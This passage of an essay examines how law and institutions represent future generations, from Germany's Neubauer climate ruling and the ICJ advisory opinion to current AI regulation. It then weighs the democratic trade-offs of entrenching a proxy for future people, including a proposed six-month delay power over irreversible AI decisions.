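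Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so cutting them that abruptly would restrict nearly every kind of freedom. Because people in the 2030s could not undo earlier emissions, the 2019 law in effect restricted their freedom in advance. The judges ruled that the law violated the younger complainants' fundamental rights because it did not spread the burden fairly over time. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out in more detail how emissions would fall after 2030.

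The judges noted that the complainants were asserting their own rights, and that people not yet born had no fundamental rights to assert. The constitution's reference to future generations imposes a duty on the state, but nobody can bring a constitutional complaint on that basis alone. In effect, the court relied on the overlap between generations. A woman aged 24 in 2021 could expect to be alive in 2070, so a rule that protected her for that long would also protect many people born in the meantime.

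The reasoning would be much less useful against a harm that no living claimant would see, such as a slow lock-in. Living people could argue that a risk of extinction in the next few decades threatened their own lives, but they would have to persuade judges that the danger was real and that the state was doing too little. The court in *Neubauer* rejected the complaint that Germany had already violated its duty to protect people from climate change.

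In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging licenses on behalf of themselves and future generations. But the children would lose the forests too, so they probably could have sued for themselves alone.

Within three months of the ruling, the German parliament raised the target for 2030 to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court had not ordered either change. The ruling forced the government to act, but with an election coming that September after years of large climate protests, living voters probably made it do more than the judges required. The ruling also left later parliaments able to change the law, and in 2024 one loosened it by dropping the binding yearly limits for separate parts of the economy.

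### What the world court and the United Nations require

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Law students in the Pacific had started a campaign for it, and Vanuatu's government led the effort to have the General Assembly request it. The Assembly's question expressly covered the legal consequences of climate damage for people of "present and future generations".

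The judges unanimously held that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails in this duty may have to stop the wrongful conduct and, if there is a sufficient causal link, compensate those it has injured. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting these duties, so governments should consider later people's interests when deciding how to carry them out. They did not create a separate claim that someone could bring for the unborn. Only states can be parties to a dispute before the court, so people born in Vanuatu in 2090 will depend on what their own government does and what earlier governments did.

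An advisory opinion is not binding as a judgment is, but the duties it describes come from treaties and customary law that bind states. Lawyers can also cite the opinion in national courts.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take future generations' interests into account, make more use of forecasting and long-term planning, and review progress in 2028, but no one can take them to court for breaking these promises. They also acknowledged a proposal for a special envoy for future generations without committing to appoint one.

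A declaration like this can still help advocates today. Averchenkova and colleagues mention a California county that has endorsed it and plans to appoint a local representative of future generations. By 2021, more than half of national constitutions referred in general terms to future generations, whereas fewer than ten did before the late 1960s. Far fewer countries have given anyone the job of acting on such references. Averchenkova and colleagues examined 72 framework laws on climate change and found that a third included some commitment to future generations, but none mentioned an institution that represents them.

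### Whether anyone speaks for future people on AI

As of late 2026, none of these commissioners or ombudsmen appears to have stopped or delayed a decision about AI. Two bodies concerned with the future have studied the subject, but neither can order a company to stop work on AI. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, has examined how automation will affect workers. Finland's Committee for the Future must consider the social effects of technology, and in 2021 it questioned a language model at a hearing.

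Of the institutions that Jones and colleagues compared, Israel's commission came closest to a mandate for technological dangers. The explanatory notes to its law mentioned harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. But the commission examined bills, and it could demand information only from bodies that the state auditor inspects. A commissioner with the same powers today could ask a ministry how it uses AI but could not demand a private developer's test results.

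The Welsh commissioner is similarly limited because the Act's duties fall on public bodies. Fülöp's former office is a better model for AI because it could act against private companies. Such an office would need technical staff and some way to act before the harm occurred, whereas an ombudsman can usually investigate smoke and sewage afterwards from the evidence they leave.

Recent AI laws give powers to regulators and living complainants. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. Someone could complain out of concern for people born in 2090, but that would give them no special standing. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, which is the nearest thing in the Act to a veto. The Commission also has a member responsible for intergenerational fairness,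 a post created in 2024, but the Act gives that commissioner no role.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers, so it helps people alive today object to risks they know about. But only the state's attorney general, who answers to current voters, can seek penalties from a company that breaks the disclosure rules.

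International agreements don't give future people a representative either. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires governments to provide remedies for human rights violations, but people who don't yet exist can't use them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Each company chose its own limits, and nobody outside the companies had a right to enforce the promise.

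These measures may protect later people by protecting the living, but none gives future people a representative, the right to sue or a veto. No official has the specific job of pointing out when a risk seems acceptable to living people but unacceptable from the point of view of later ones.

### The entrenchment dilemma

Gregory and Maheshwari argue, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it would be undemocratic to protect future generations by creating an office that later governments cannot abolish. They are replying to Barrett and Schmidt, who think that democracies can reform themselves to give the far future much more weight.

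According to Gregory and Maheshwari, an institution that really protected the far future would have to be permanent, because a council that voters could dissolve at the next election could not complete a project lasting a century. Its decisions would have to be hard to reverse, or a government could leave the council in place and ignore it. Specialists would run it, because most voters and legislators cannot judge the probability of rare disasters. It would need protection from public pressure. If it counted trillions of possible future people equally with people alive today, it would have to put future people's interests first in any serious conflict.

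They then compare this institution with democracy. Democratic officials must have their authority renewed regularly, answer to the people they govern, and make decisions that later majorities can change, so no generation permanently decides how its successors will live. Gregory and Maheshwari conclude that a country that replaced all these features would no longer be a democracy, even if it kept holding elections. They accept that avoiding extinction might justify this loss.

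One example is a constitutional rule that requires a 90 percent majority to change AI safety protocols. If the protocols turned out to be harmful, 11 percent of legislators could keep them in force. A rule adopted on behalf of future generations would then subject them to something very like lock-in.

If a present majority can abolish the proxy for future generations, it may disappear when they most need it, but if no majority can abolish it, people born later have no later chance to correct its mistakes. The proxy may also be wrong about what they want. Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, suggests testing claims to represent future people by looking backwards. We are the future people of earlier generations, but few of us would say that a dead dictator represented us whenever he talked about his nation's future.

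A reader commenting on Gregory and Maheshwari's essay makes the good objection that a policy a simple majority can repeal still does some good until it is repealed, even if someone who cares only about the far future may want a 90 percent rule. Advocates of animal welfare might likewise prefer laws that nobody could repeal, but that doesn't make animal welfare incompatible with democracy. The commenter also thinks that people who care about the far future should want to leave many decisions to later people, who will know more.

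The experience of Hungary and Wales partly supports this reply. Decisions about a road or a power plant can outlast the official who influenced them. But protection against extinction has to last as long as the danger does, so if an office closes after preventing disasters for five years, someone else has to take over.

Otten's master's thesis, *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, disputes the claim that giving a proxy more power makes it less legitimate. Otten argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, democracy requires a representative for future people, with a veto over laws that would seriously harm them. This answers the complaint that the unborn have no place in a democracy. However, it does not show that a particular official knows what they need, and it would not have stopped the Knesset from leaving the post vacant.

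### Powers that leave a next round

Several compromises would make a proxy more secure without taking the final decision away from later citizens. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) suggests letting an office for future generations propose laws but not delay or block them. Legislators could vote its proposals down, but they could no longer keep an issue off the agenda. This would help if nobody had thought to regulate a dangerous technology, but not if a company was about to release it.

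The rule for abolishing an office could also be slower without being much stricter. Sweden requires two votes for a constitutional amendment, with an election between them. A similar rule for abolishing an office would give voters a chance to object, and a simple majority in parliament would still be enough. Suppose each newly elected parliament has a one-in-five chance of wanting to abolish an office for future generations. If one vote is enough, the office has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten parliaments. If two successive parliaments have to agree, its chance rises to 73 percent. In practice, the second figure would be lower, because governments often win re-election and keep their opinions.

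Another possibility is to let the proxy act only on irreversible decisions. It would have no say over taxes, pensions or ordinary roads, but it could delay an irreversible step for six months while outside experts examined the risks. Elected legislators would then decide. Thompson's trustees would have a similar power over laws that threatened later democratic control. For AI, a proxy might delay a company's plan to publish a model's weights, or a government's proposal to give an AI system powers that no later government could take back.

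Gregory and Maheshwari write that in a democracy "no generation permanently binds its successors", which is a reason to let a proxy for future generations delay irreversible steps by six months. A present majority that takes such a step binds its successors, perhaps more completely than any constitution could. After a six-month delay, the legislature can still go ahead, so if the proxy is mistaken, the main loss is the benefit the step would have brought in those six months.

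Somebody would have to decide which steps were irreversible, and the people who wanted to take them would have an incentive to call them reversible. A court could settle disputes, but judges might not know that training a certain model was dangerous until the training was over. The proxy could also turn a delay into a veto by repeatedly asking for another six months, so the law would have to limit it to one delay per proposal.
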